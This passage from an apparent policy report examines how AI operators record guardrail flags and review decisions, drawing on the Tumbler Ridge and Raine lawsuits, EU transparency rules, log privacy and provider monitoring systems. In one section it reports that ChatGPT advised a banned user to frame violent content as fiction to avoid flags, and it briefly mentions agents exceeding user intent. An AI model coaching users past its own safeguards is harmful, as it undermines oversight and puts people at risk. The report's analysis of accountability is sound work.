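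OpenAI had by then changed its referral standard. O'Leary wrote in her letter of February 26 that the company had made its criteria more flexible "several months" earlier, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that OpenAI would refer the June account under the new criteria. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when asked exactly when the changes took effect. If the new standard took effect while the second account was active, OpenAI could have reopened the June case before the attack.

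Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that in March the minister asked OpenAI to reassess whether to refer each message it had flagged in the past year to the RCMP. To redo a review like this, a company needs the original text. It also needs the standard the first reviewer applied and the reasons for the decision, or it can't tell whether a different result comes from new criteria or from a reviewer who disagrees with the first one.

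### What the plaintiffs allege

Everything above comes from OpenAI's own statements or from facts that nobody seriously disputes. The lawsuits go much further. According to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026), British Columbia's complaint alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral to the RCMP and that the company's leadership refused. No court has yet tested these allegations.

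The number of reviewers in the Tumbler Ridge case is uncertain. Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports a claim that 12 employees reviewed the conversations and saw a serious threat. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports a claim that two reviewers believed the threat was credible and recommended contacting Canadian authorities. In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the law firm Edelson, which represents victims' families, cites press reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some of them wanted to call the police. These accounts may be compatible, since a dozen people could have reviewed the activity and only two formally recommended contacting the authorities.

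The two sides also disagree about who decided. Thirty complaints filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the safety team. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denying this. Kwon said that the investigators report to him, that the head of global affairs was not involved in the original referral decision, and that public relations played no part. One of the complaints makes its claim "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes it but cannot yet prove it first-hand.

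Less is known about how OpenAI handled the second account. Mark Follman, a *Mother Jones* journalist, reviewed large parts of the shooter's ChatGPT history. According to Follman, she told ChatGPT about the ban, and it suggested presenting violent content as fictional or hypothetical to avoid another flag. When ChatGPT refused a request, she often repeated it or changed it slightly. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, including whether its systems ever flagged this account and, if so, what the company did. Investigators would need to know whether the account was flagged to tell whether detection failed or whether they should examine the review.

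### The fight over the records

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September 2026 that the province had asked OpenAI for the chat history and that the company had refused. According to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), a report by The Canadian Press, the province's privacy commissioner's office first asked OpenAI in February about its policies, its practices and its applications' interactions with the shooter, but OpenAI did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to provide the information. In October, the office announced that OpenAI had asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review that order.

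In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the California lawsuits, arguing that the cases belonged in British Columbia, partly because witnesses and records were there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California. Who reviewed a flag, and where, can therefore affect which court hears a case.

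In November OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. McIntyre reports that OpenAI argued that the US Constitution's First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it does books and video games, and that the company had no duty to warn the police. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, had compared OpenAI to a psychotherapist, who in California can have a duty to protect people threatened by a patient. OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

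OpenAI also tried to keep the chat logs sealed, and largely lost. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The parties must propose a way to file those under seal. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but its arguments failed because neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. OpenAI also had not shown that a US law protecting electronic communications applied to ChatGPT. The judge added that news coverage had already made many of the conversations public.

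The logs should show what the shooter and ChatGPT wrote to each other. They are unlikely to show what OpenAI's employees recommended in June 2025, or who overruled them, if anyone did. The court would need the company's internal records to find that out.

### A record of the review

The next table shows a review record for an invented case in which a user writes about attacking a former workplace. Each field covers a question people have asked about Tumbler Ridge.

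| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Case and flag | Case C-907, opened after flagged request R-77140 on June 3, 08:12 UTC |
| Material reviewed | 14 flagged messages and the conversations they came from; 60 other conversations not opened |
| Reviewer | Employee 31, investigations team, June 3, 10:40 to 11:25 UTC |
| Referral standard | Version 6, in force since March 1 |
| Recommendation | Refer to police |
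| Decision | Close the account; do not refer |
| Decision-maker | Employee 12, duty manager, June 4, 16:05 UTC |
| Reasons | The user named a target but gave no date or means; version 6 requires all three |
| Action taken | Account closed June 4, 16:20 UTC; police not contacted |
| Later accounts | Account 8853, linked on September 9 through a payment card; case reopened |

The recommendation and the decision need separate fields. If the operator stored only "do not refer", a reader would assume that everyone agreed, even if someone had argued for a referral. Each reviewer's opinion also needs its own entry, written before the decision. Otherwise a manager could summarise twelve opinions in one sentence, and nobody could later tell whether two people or ten had wanted to call the police.

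The record should list the material the reviewers saw, which operators can easily forget to include. A reviewer who saw 14 alarming messages may have reached a different judgment from one who read all the user's conversations. In a letter, O'Leary defends the June decision as based on "what we could see at that time", but outsiders can check that only if they know what the reviewers saw. The record should also show whether the reviewers saw the user's age, earlier flags or other accounts.

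A record should name the referral standard used, so that reviewers can tell whether to criticize the standard or the person who applied it. If version 6 required a target, a date and a means, the duty manager applied it correctly and any fault lay in the standard, but if it required only a credible threat, the manager made a mistake. OpenAI could face either criticism over the June account, because the company says the case fell short of the old standard and would meet the new one. The operator has to keep the full text of each version and the date it took effect, because reviewers can't check what version 6 required if someone has overwritten it.

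When an operator reassesses an old case, as the minister asked OpenAI to do, it should add a new entry and leave the original unchanged. The new entry should note what the reviewer knew. Someone who rereads a conversation after a shooting will find warnings in sentences that looked ambiguous eight months earlier, and an investigator should be able to tell the later judgment from the original one.

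The field for later accounts has to link the earlier and later accounts' records to each other. A reviewer who opens account 8853 in September should see that the operator closed an earlier account over threats of violence, because that history makes a mildly worrying message more concerning. The earlier account's record should also show whether the later account produced any flags, and an explicit "none" is better than a blank.

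Finally, the action field should include what the operator chose not to do. Police and courts are often most interested in these decisions, but an ordinary log omits them because nothing happened.

### Counts and scores in Raine v. OpenAI

In a lawsuit over a different death, the parents argue from guardrail scores without a review record. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint in Raine v. OpenAI alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The complaint also says that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The parents argue that OpenAI could see the danger growing and neither ended the conversations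 nor alerted anyone.

The rise over time is better evidence than the totals because it depends much less on where OpenAI set its threshold. A service that acted only on scores above 90% would have had 23 messages to deal with, and one that acted on scores above 50% would have had 181. More than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or lower. To judge whether OpenAI ignored its own warnings, a court would need to know which score was supposed to trigger which response, and whether any person saw the flags. A field showing whether a person reviewed the flag would be far more informative here than another count.

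According to the complaint, Adam also mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It said that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he violated its terms by getting around its safety measures, and that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. Some of ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions may well come from messages urging him to get help. A word count can't separate those messages from any that encouraged suicide, so records should link every count to the messages it includes.

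However, the complaint also says that OpenAI's moderation classifier gave a self-harm risk of 0% to the last photograph Adam sent, which showed a noose. If the classifier produced that score during the conversation, it is evidence that the classifier missed a violation in real time. But the score could also have been calculated later, because anyone with a transcript can run it through the company's free classifier, possibly in a newer version. Every score used as evidence should therefore include the date it was calculated and the classifier's version.

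### Europe's statements of reasons

Social media companies already write structured records of moderation decisions on an enormous scale. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a service that hosts users' content must usually give a user a "statement of reasons" when it removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account. The statement has to cover:

- the restriction, and where relevant its duration and the countries it applies to
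- the facts behind the decision, including whether it followed a complaint
- any use of automation to find the content or make the decision
- the law or the term of service that the content broke, with an explanation
- the ways the user can challenge the decision

All but the smallest online platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023.

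Guardrail operators could copy much of this. The Act separates automated detection from automated decisions, which would help when a classifier raises a flag and a person closes the account. It also requires a specific ground, so "violated our policies" is not enough. However, a statement of reasons doesn't identify the reviewer, the recommendation or the decision-maker, and the duty arises only when a service restricts something. The format would therefore cover closing an account over threats, but not a decision against calling the police.

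The public database also shows that structured records can be unreliable. In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared these with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, most of all at X. The platforms had only partly followed the intended structure, in part because the database's fields did not fully suit what they had to report.

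*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million statements from November 2023. It found some gains in transparency but continuing problems with compliance, because the format left platforms a lot of discretion over what to disclose. A busy company has little reason to choose a precise category if the form also offers a broad one.

Both studies cover the database's first months, and platforms may have improved since. Part of the problem is also scale, because the 353 million statements average about 41 per second. That is too many for people to write, so most of the explanations were probably standard text. Decisions about whether to call the police are much rarer, and an operator can reasonably expect a person to write a few specific sentences about each one. The software can also catch obvious contradictions before it accepts an entry, such as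 a decision dated before the review or a "human decision" with no employee recorded.

### The case against writing down reasons

A company's lawyers might advise against recording any of this. The most damaging allegation in British Columbia's complaint is that reviewers recommended a referral and their leaders refused. A company that records recommendations and reasons in separate fields would be creating evidence of this kind for anyone who sues it. Its employees might then write as little as possible or discuss difficult cases only by phone.

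Companies might also refer too many people to the police, since following a recommendation to refer someone protects them from being sued for ignoring it. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that low reporting standards could expose users to police investigations or worse, and would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 flagged accounts, and ten of the users are planning violence. Under a strict standard, the company refers 50 users, including five of the ten. A company worried about lawsuits refers 1,000, including eight of the ten. It finds three more dangerous people, but reports 992 harmless users to the police instead of 45.

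Geist would judge a company by its process and whether it followed that process. Companies would have to publish their standards for escalating a case, along with yearly totals of disclosures to governments and the police. The totals would help outsiders notice defensive referral, because a company that suddenly reported twenty times as many users would have to explain why. Under this approach, a written reason can protect a company. In the invented workplace case, the duty manager can show that the decision followed version 6, even if the outcome was terrible.

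Keeping quiet doesn't prevent lawsuits either. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs sued without the internal record, and OpenAI has had to answer allegations about its executives with public statements that outsiders can't check. A dated entry naming the decision-maker would support Kwon's account better than an emailed denial if the account is right, but it would hurt OpenAI badly if the account is wrong. This argument is therefore more persuasive to the public than to a company that expects to lose.

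None of these replies is based on evidence about how reviewers behave when they know a court may read their notes. Operators can still require the same fields whether or not a reviewer refers a case to the police, so that nobody refers one just to avoid paperwork. They can also ask for short factual reasons tied to the standard, such as "no date or means given", and discourage speculation about the user's character. They can set their software to keep a case open until the recommendation, decision and reasons are complete. An employee could still settle the matter by phone and fill in the form afterwards, but would then have to enter a name and a time on a false account.

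## How can records be kept without exposing private conversations?

The review record for the user who wrote about attacking a former workplace contains alarming messages, an account number and an employee's recommendation to call the police. If the threat was never real, that user could lose a job or suffer worse if the record leaked. Operators can reduce the danger by storing less text, hiding identities or deleting records sooner, but each measure also leaves the next investigator with less evidence.

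### Why guardrail records are so sensitive

Suppose a service flags 2,000 of its million monthly conversations. A thief who stole 2,000 conversations at random would get mostly recipes, homework and work emails. The 2,000 flagged conversations would contain far more about suicide, abuse, drugs and crime, and each would have a label that made it easy to find. Many would also describe relatives, patients or colleagues who never used the service and don't know it has a record of them.

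The labels can also be wrong. In an invented example, a user writes: "I'm a nurse at St Anne's and fentanyl went missing from my ward on Tuesday. How much would be dangerous?" The guardrail scores the message 0.83 for illegal drugs and blocks it. She may be worried about a colleague, but the record now connects a nurse, a hospital and a date with a drug crime. In the hypothetical service with the 0.80 threshold, ten of Monday's 25 blocks were false alarms, so 40% of the block records would attach a harmful label to a harmless request.

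Business users have different secrets, including source code, merger plans and passwords. Logging the findings of a guardrail that looks for leaked passwords is particularly risky, because the log will contain the passwords if it includes the text the guardrail detected.

### How LiteLLM's guardrail log could expose credentials

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway for models from many companies. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (March 18, 2026) describes a fault in how the gateway logged guardrail results. While LiteLLM processes a request, it holds the request's headers, which are technical lines sent with a web message and can include the customer's API key.

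If an operator's custom guardrail returned the whole request instead of a short verdict, LiteLLM copied everything into the log without removing the headers. Keys in those headers could then appear in plain text in the spending logs, which administrators can open, and in OpenTelemetry traces, which anyone with access to the tracing system can read. The fault did not let outsiders bypass LiteLLM's login checks, but stolen keys are valuable, and the activist hacker used other people's keys to run a whole campaign.

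LiteLLM lists the duration of the incident as unknown, so operators can't easily tell which old logs to search. It advises those with affected guardrails to upgrade, check any logs they kept and replace every credential that might have appeared in them.

A safer logger would copy only approved fields, such as the verdict, score, threshold and versions. An investigator may sometimes miss a useful detail that nobody thought to approve, but that is a minor loss compared with having to predict every secret that a custom guardrail might return.

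### When a company sells its users' chats

A company that protects its records well can still sell them. For example, if an AI companion service goes bankrupt, another company could buy the platform along with its users' chats.

If another company acquired the records, it would hold conversations that people had confided to the first company. The new owner might not keep the first company's promise to handle the data carefully, but it could not acquire conversations that had already been deleted.

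### Hiding the text

Redaction removes sensitive details before the service stores a message. A nurse's message might become "I'm a nurse at [HOSPITAL] and fentanyl went missing from my ward on [DAY]." An engineer could still see why the classifier flagged it. But redaction software can miss unusual details, such as a nickname or a rare illness, and the remaining words may identify someone who works on a small ward.

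Redaction also prevents an exact replay, because the classifier scored the original words. If a badly written rule had blocked the message because of the hospital's name, redaction would have removed the cause of the mistake. The record should therefore note the type and position of each removed detail, and use one placeholder per person throughout.

Some operators store a fingerprint in place of the text. A plain hash is a fingerprint that anyone can calculate from the original words. Nobody can reverse the calculation, but a thief can guess the words, hash the guess and check for a match. A nine-digit identity number has a billion possible values, which a computer testing 100 million a second would get through in ten seconds. Common prompts are just as exposed, because a thief can hash a list of ten million and look for matches. Even "Is Daniel cheating on me?" is easy to find by trying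 every common first name.

The nurse's whole message would be much harder to guess, unless the operator also followed Microsoft's advice to log the first 80 characters. Those characters would give a thief more than half of her message and make the rest easier to work out. Plain hashes protect access tokens well because tokens are long and random, but prompts need stronger protection.

A keyed hash includes a secret key in the calculation:

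fingerprint = H(secret key, text)

A thief who steals the log without the key can't test guesses about what a prompt said. The operator can still recognise an exact repeat of a prompt, and an investigator who already has a suspicious prompt can ask the operator to check whether it appears in the log. Anyone with the key can test guesses, so the key should be stored on a different system from the records.

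Changing the key regularly limits the damage if someone steals it, but fingerprints made with the old key won't match those made with the new one. If the operator changes the key on the first of each month, the same prompt sent on January 31 and February 1 will have two different fingerprints. Each record should identify which key was used, so that nobody mistakes this difference for a change in wording.

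Unlike either kind of hash, embeddings can match reworded prompts, but only because they preserve much of the prompts' meaning. An operator should therefore protect embeddings as carefully as the prompt text.

### Separating names and dividing keys

Another option is to keep the text but hide which account it came from. The guardrail record contains a random number, such as 4471, and a separate table with stricter access links that number to an account. An engineer studying drift doesn't need the table. A safety team can count the denials for user 4471 and ask for a name only if the pattern justifies it.

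This protects people less than it seems to, because the nurse may give her name in a message, and a long series of messages can identify her even if she doesn't. EU privacy law treats the numbered records as personal data as long as the operator has the table. Giving her a new number every week would reveal less about her, but it would also hide an attacker who spreads an attempt over a month.

Encryption protects stored text from a thief who doesn't have the key. The operator can also give someone else control of the key. Under the key management system OpenAI offers businesses, OpenAI creates a data key to encrypt the customer's content, and the customer's system then encrypts that data key with a master key the customer manages. With this kind of arrangement, a provider can read the stored content only after the customer's system decrypts the data key. Anthropic also offers customer-managed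 keys, and the customer's audit log records every operation Anthropic performs with them.

When the customer holds the key, an investigator depends on the customer to unlock the records. If the customer is under suspicion or has gone out of business, the evidence may remain locked. An operator that keeps its own keys can reduce this risk by dividing a key among three employees so that any two can open a record. No employee can then read the nurse's message alone, and an investigation can continue if one of the three leaves.

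Destroying a key effectively deletes everything encrypted with it, including old backups that the operator might struggle to find. OpenAI, for example, says that when a business stops using its own keys, the existing data remains "permanently inaccessible". Routine key replacement doesn't have this effect, because the old data can still be decrypted.

Deleting records by destroying their encryption key works only if the operator plans the keys in advance. Deleting one person's records requires a separate key for each person, and deleting one month's records requires one for each month. Any unencrypted copies elsewhere remain readable, as the headers in LiteLLM's traces would have. The deletion is also permanent, so two people should have to approve it, because an employee who wants to hide a mistake could otherwise destroy the key to the evidence.

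### Keeping scores longer than conversations

An operator can also delete the text early and keep the less revealing fields longer. The table gives the retention periods that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their ordinary services and for customers with zero data retention, but does not cover the newer systems described below.

| Service | Ordinary text | Flagged text | Classifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
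| Anthropic, consumer accounts | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years if the chat was flagged |
| Anthropic, business API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years if the chat was flagged |
| Anthropic, older zero retention | Not stored after the answer | Up to 2 years | Kept, with no separate period given |
| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days by default | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm | Same as the text |
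| OpenAI, zero retention | Not stored after processing | Only images flagged as possible child sexual abuse | No separate period given |

The retention periods for business customers come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and the exception for flagged text under zero retention comes from Anthropic's *API and data retention*. For ordinary API requests, the first promises deletion within 30 days, while the second says Anthropic doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. Both can be true, because immediate deletion also meets a 30-day limit, but a customer can't tell whether an ordinary prompt still exists on the tenth day.

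A business may also have a much longer record from Claude Code. If transcripts of sessions run on employees' own computers are available through Anthropic's compliance service, Anthropic keeps them for six years unless the business sets a different period.

OpenAI keeps no monitoring log for requests to its free moderation classifier. If a company uses that classifier as a guardrail and doesn't store the scores itself, there will be no record of them.

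Keeping scores longer than text often makes sense. In the poisoning case, the score, threshold and versions were enough to show that Wednesday's change had let the message through. But the same arrangement could be unfair to the nurse. Five years later, her file might contain a score of 0.83 for illegal drugs but not the message itself, so neither she nor anyone else could check whether the classifier had been right.

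An operator that keeps scores for years should store the result of any human review with them. When a reviewer finds that a flag was a mistake, the operator can remove the link to the person and keep the score for its error statistics.

### Watching who reads the records

Anthropic says that, by default, its staff can't read stored conversations with the models covered by its 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in particular circumstances, such as when an automated system flags the content. Each reading creates a log entry that the reviewers can't suppress or change.

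An access log like this adds almost no work for an investigator, and it lets the company identify an employee who read a celebrity's conversations out of curiosity. But it can't stop the employee from reading them, and it works only if someone checks it. A case number in each entry would make checking much easier, because the auditor could look for readings that aren't tied to a case. Readings by people and by software also need separate labels, or a few human readings will be hard to find among millions of automated ones. The log also needs protection, since it shows who is under investigation.

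### Studying conversations in groups

People can answer many questions about guardrails without reading individual conversations. Clio, a tool Anthropic described in 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details. It then groups similar summaries, writes a description of each group and drops groups that are too small. It also checks the descriptions for any remaining private information.

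Clio lets Anthropic's staff see that many people are asking for help with one kind of task without seeing who they are. The company reported that Clio had helped it find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. The pattern across the accounts broke the rules, although no individual conversation did.

The minimum group size protects the nurse, whose question might be the only one of its kind, but it also hides a lone attacker with an unusual plan. A group description also can't show why one message scored 0.71. Clio is therefore most useful for finding coordinated abuse and changes in traffic, and an operator would still need individual records to reconstruct a failure. A model must still read every conversation it summarises, so the method limits only what people can see.

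### Why Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed over retention

In 2026 the two companies disagreed on whether business customers could use the most capable models with zero data retention, but they agreed that some attacks are visible only when several requests are viewed together.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on June 9. It covers the Mythos and Fable models, including access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Two months earlier, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, says the theft of a business's credentials is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A system that immediately discards each conversation has no earlier activity to compare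 new traffic with. The company says it did not introduce the rule to train models on customers' data.

These are good reasons to keep something for a while, but they don't show that 30 days is the right period or that Anthropic has to keep the text itself.

In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across requests without letting its staff see the text. OpenAI argued that compulsory data retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and their promises to the people they serve. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* of why OpenAI still needs context. A user might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another.

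According to Axios, Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that its rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 because of the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have stored the foundation's secret questions.

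Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert.

### How both companies moved the records to their customers

The positions have since become much closer. On September 1 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets eligible businesses keep the stored conversations in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic offered them zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a public beta began in November.

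Under this system, a bank stores its prompts and answers with Amazon or Google and can encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's software examines a moving window of recent traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or signs of stolen credentials. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert, called a Safety Case, that contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team collects the alert and investigates. According to Pogorelec, the system can also reveal an agent that has gone beyond its user's intentions, for example by breaking into an internal database. When a business reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service, the cloud company, not Anthropic, runs the monitoring.

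The drawbacks of this arrangement are that the bank pays for the storage and Anthropic turns off some features, including batch processing, in which customers submit many requests at once.

OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide to the rules by the consultancy Convective. When a safety classifier refers a request or a sampling policy selects one, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location. If an automated check then finds a risk, OpenAI's staff see the alert's category and severity but not the conversation. The customer receives the full alert and can share text with OpenAI in an appeal.

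Sampling is valuable because it can include requests that were classified as harmless. Without it, the stored records would leave out most of the violations that the classifiers missed, as a log of blocked requests does.

OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers, with written notice, and describes two alternatives. Under the first, it stores encrypted content on its own servers and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under the second, its staff may read content that classifiers have flagged. OpenAI can impose this second arrangement when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. The second arrangement looks a lot like Anthropic's original rule.

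### What an investigator could recover

Suppose a thief steals a bank's API key and spends ten days asking a model for help with attacking another company. The table shows which records should be available if the investigation starts two weeks or two months after the last request, assuming the bank keeps no logs of its own.

| Arrangement | After two weeks | After two months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | All prompts and answers, stored by Anthropic or the cloud provider | Flagged conversations and their scores |
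| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Prompts and answers in the bank's storage, and any alert | Any alert, and text the bank chose to keep |
| Private Safety Processing | Selected prompts and answers in the bank's storage, and any alert | Any alert, and text the bank chose to keep |
| Anthropic's older zero retention | Classifier results and flagged conversations | Classifier results and flagged conversations |

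The newer systems should work well here because the bank is a victim and wants to find the thief. Its security team also knows which employees normally use the key and for what, so it may recognise the theft faster than a reviewer at Anthropic or OpenAI could.

If someone at the bank is responsible, the bank, as the customer, holds the evidence against itself. An administrator with access to the storage might delete the records, or the bank might refuse to hand them over. OpenAI's index could show that a record had existed, but it couldn't restore the conversation. Under Anthropic's original rule, Anthropic kept its own copy, which the bank's administrator couldn't delete.

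Providers also become less able to correct their guardrails. If a bank's team decides that an alert was a false alarm, the provider's engineers can learn why only if the bank tells them. An alert that contains only "cyber misuse, high severity" doesn't show whether the classifier reacted to an attack or to a routine security test. Alerts should therefore include the classifier and policy versions and the number of requests involved, which would help engineers without revealing any text. Customers could return a verdict of "confirmed", "false alarm" or "unclear" for each alert.

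A court might also have to look for evidence in a customer's storage instead of the AI company's. In a copyright lawsuit brought by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention because it had never stored their data. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had explained whether someone suing it could obtain records held in a customer's storage.

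### What outsiders have tested

Even when customers control the storage, they have to trust the monitoring software to send out only the alert, because it must decrypt and read a conversation to judge it. DeepLearning.AI's analysis, published soon after the two announcements, found that neither company had explained in detail how its software would limit what it sends out or published an independent audit of its design. Pogorelec's account of the November beta mentions no outside test of Anthropic's system. More than 100 businesses helped Anthropic design the system, and several banks have praised it, but a customer's approval is much weaker evidence than a published test.

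Technical methods could replace some of this trust. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, discusses two of them in a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Confidential computing runs software in a protected part of a computer that the machine's owner can't inspect. Remote attestation produces signed evidence of which software is running there, so a customer could unlock its records only for software it has approved.

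Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because each new version of the monitor needs new evidence, and a customer who approves updates automatically gains little. A guardrail record should include the version of the monitor that processed the conversation, so investigators can later identify the conversations a faulty version handled.

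An outside evaluator could test the privacy claim by placing marked conversations in a customer's storage and asking the provider's staff to try to recover them. Detection needs a separate test, because a system that reveals nothing to the provider's staff could still miss most attacks. For this test, the evaluator would spread simulated attacks over several sessions and accounts and mix them with ordinary work. The results should include the share of attacks that produced an alert and the number of false alarms.

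## What does the law require to be kept, deleted and reported?

Prompts that OpenAI's new safety system stores for business customers expire after 30 days. The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs for at least six months, while EU privacy law requires them to delete personal data they no longer need. Other laws give companies days or hours to report certain incidents, and a court can order a company to stop deleting records during a lawsuit. Lawmakers wrote few of these rules with guardrails in mind, so operators have to work out which ones apply to their guardrail records.

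### Which systems the EU's logging rules cover

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or sorting emergency patients. Others are safety-related parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The classification depends mainly on the purpose the provider intended, so an ordinary chatbot usually falls outside both groups, even if people ask it about their health or debts.

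The bank's mortgage assistant is probably not high-risk if it only explains products and looks up rates. If the bank also uses it to judge whether a customer is likely to repay a loan, it becomes high-risk, because the Act lists creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced online by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must keep these logs for at least six months, according to the law firm activeMind.legal's copy of *Article 19*. The European Commission's copy of *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

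Both duties cover only logs the company controls. If a bank stores its prompts in its own cloud account, as Anthropic's newer arrangement allows, the bank would probably have to keep those logs, and Anthropic might have only an alert.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them. The table follows the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

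| High-risk system | When the logging duties begin |
|---|---|
| Listed for its purpose, such as credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | August 2, 2028 |
| In use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| Intended for use by public authorities | August 2, 2030, at the latest, if already in use |

The exception for older systems could last for years. A bank that launches a credit-scoring assistant in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design would not have to keep logs under these articles. Replacing the main model might well count as a significant change, but raising a guardrail's threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 probably wouldn't. A dated history of model and policy versions would let a regulator check when the logging duty began.

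### What the EU requires in a log

Article 12 requires logs to record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help providers and deployers monitor the system. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result.

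For every other high-risk system, companies have to choose the fields. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't prescribe any fields for an agent's tool calls, changes to its memory or delegated tasks. The Act also doesn't mention a guardrail's score, threshold or policy version. Technical standards may eventually add detail, but Smith reported in June 2026 that the two main ones were still unfinished.

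Some of the Act's powers apply to ordinary chatbots. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the most widely used models, is the only authority for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It can order such a provider to retain any data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance with the Act, but the order can't recover logs that have already been deleted.

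The AI Office also has five years to penalise a violation, but the minimum period for keeping logs is six months. A company could therefore face a case after lawfully deleting every log from the period in question.

Another part of the Omnibus gives operators of image generators a practical reason to keep guardrail records. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers a general-purpose image generator only if such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, lists "runtime prompt guardrails", content filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. Under the regulation, providers are also expected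 to take reasonable corrective steps when users get around these safeguards.

The ban does not itself require a log. But to be adequate, safeguards must follow the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such images, which would be hard for a provider to show without records. Besides a count of blocked requests, the provider would also need the results from a sample of allowed requests and a record of how it responded to each known evasion method.

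### How China treats ordinary chatbots

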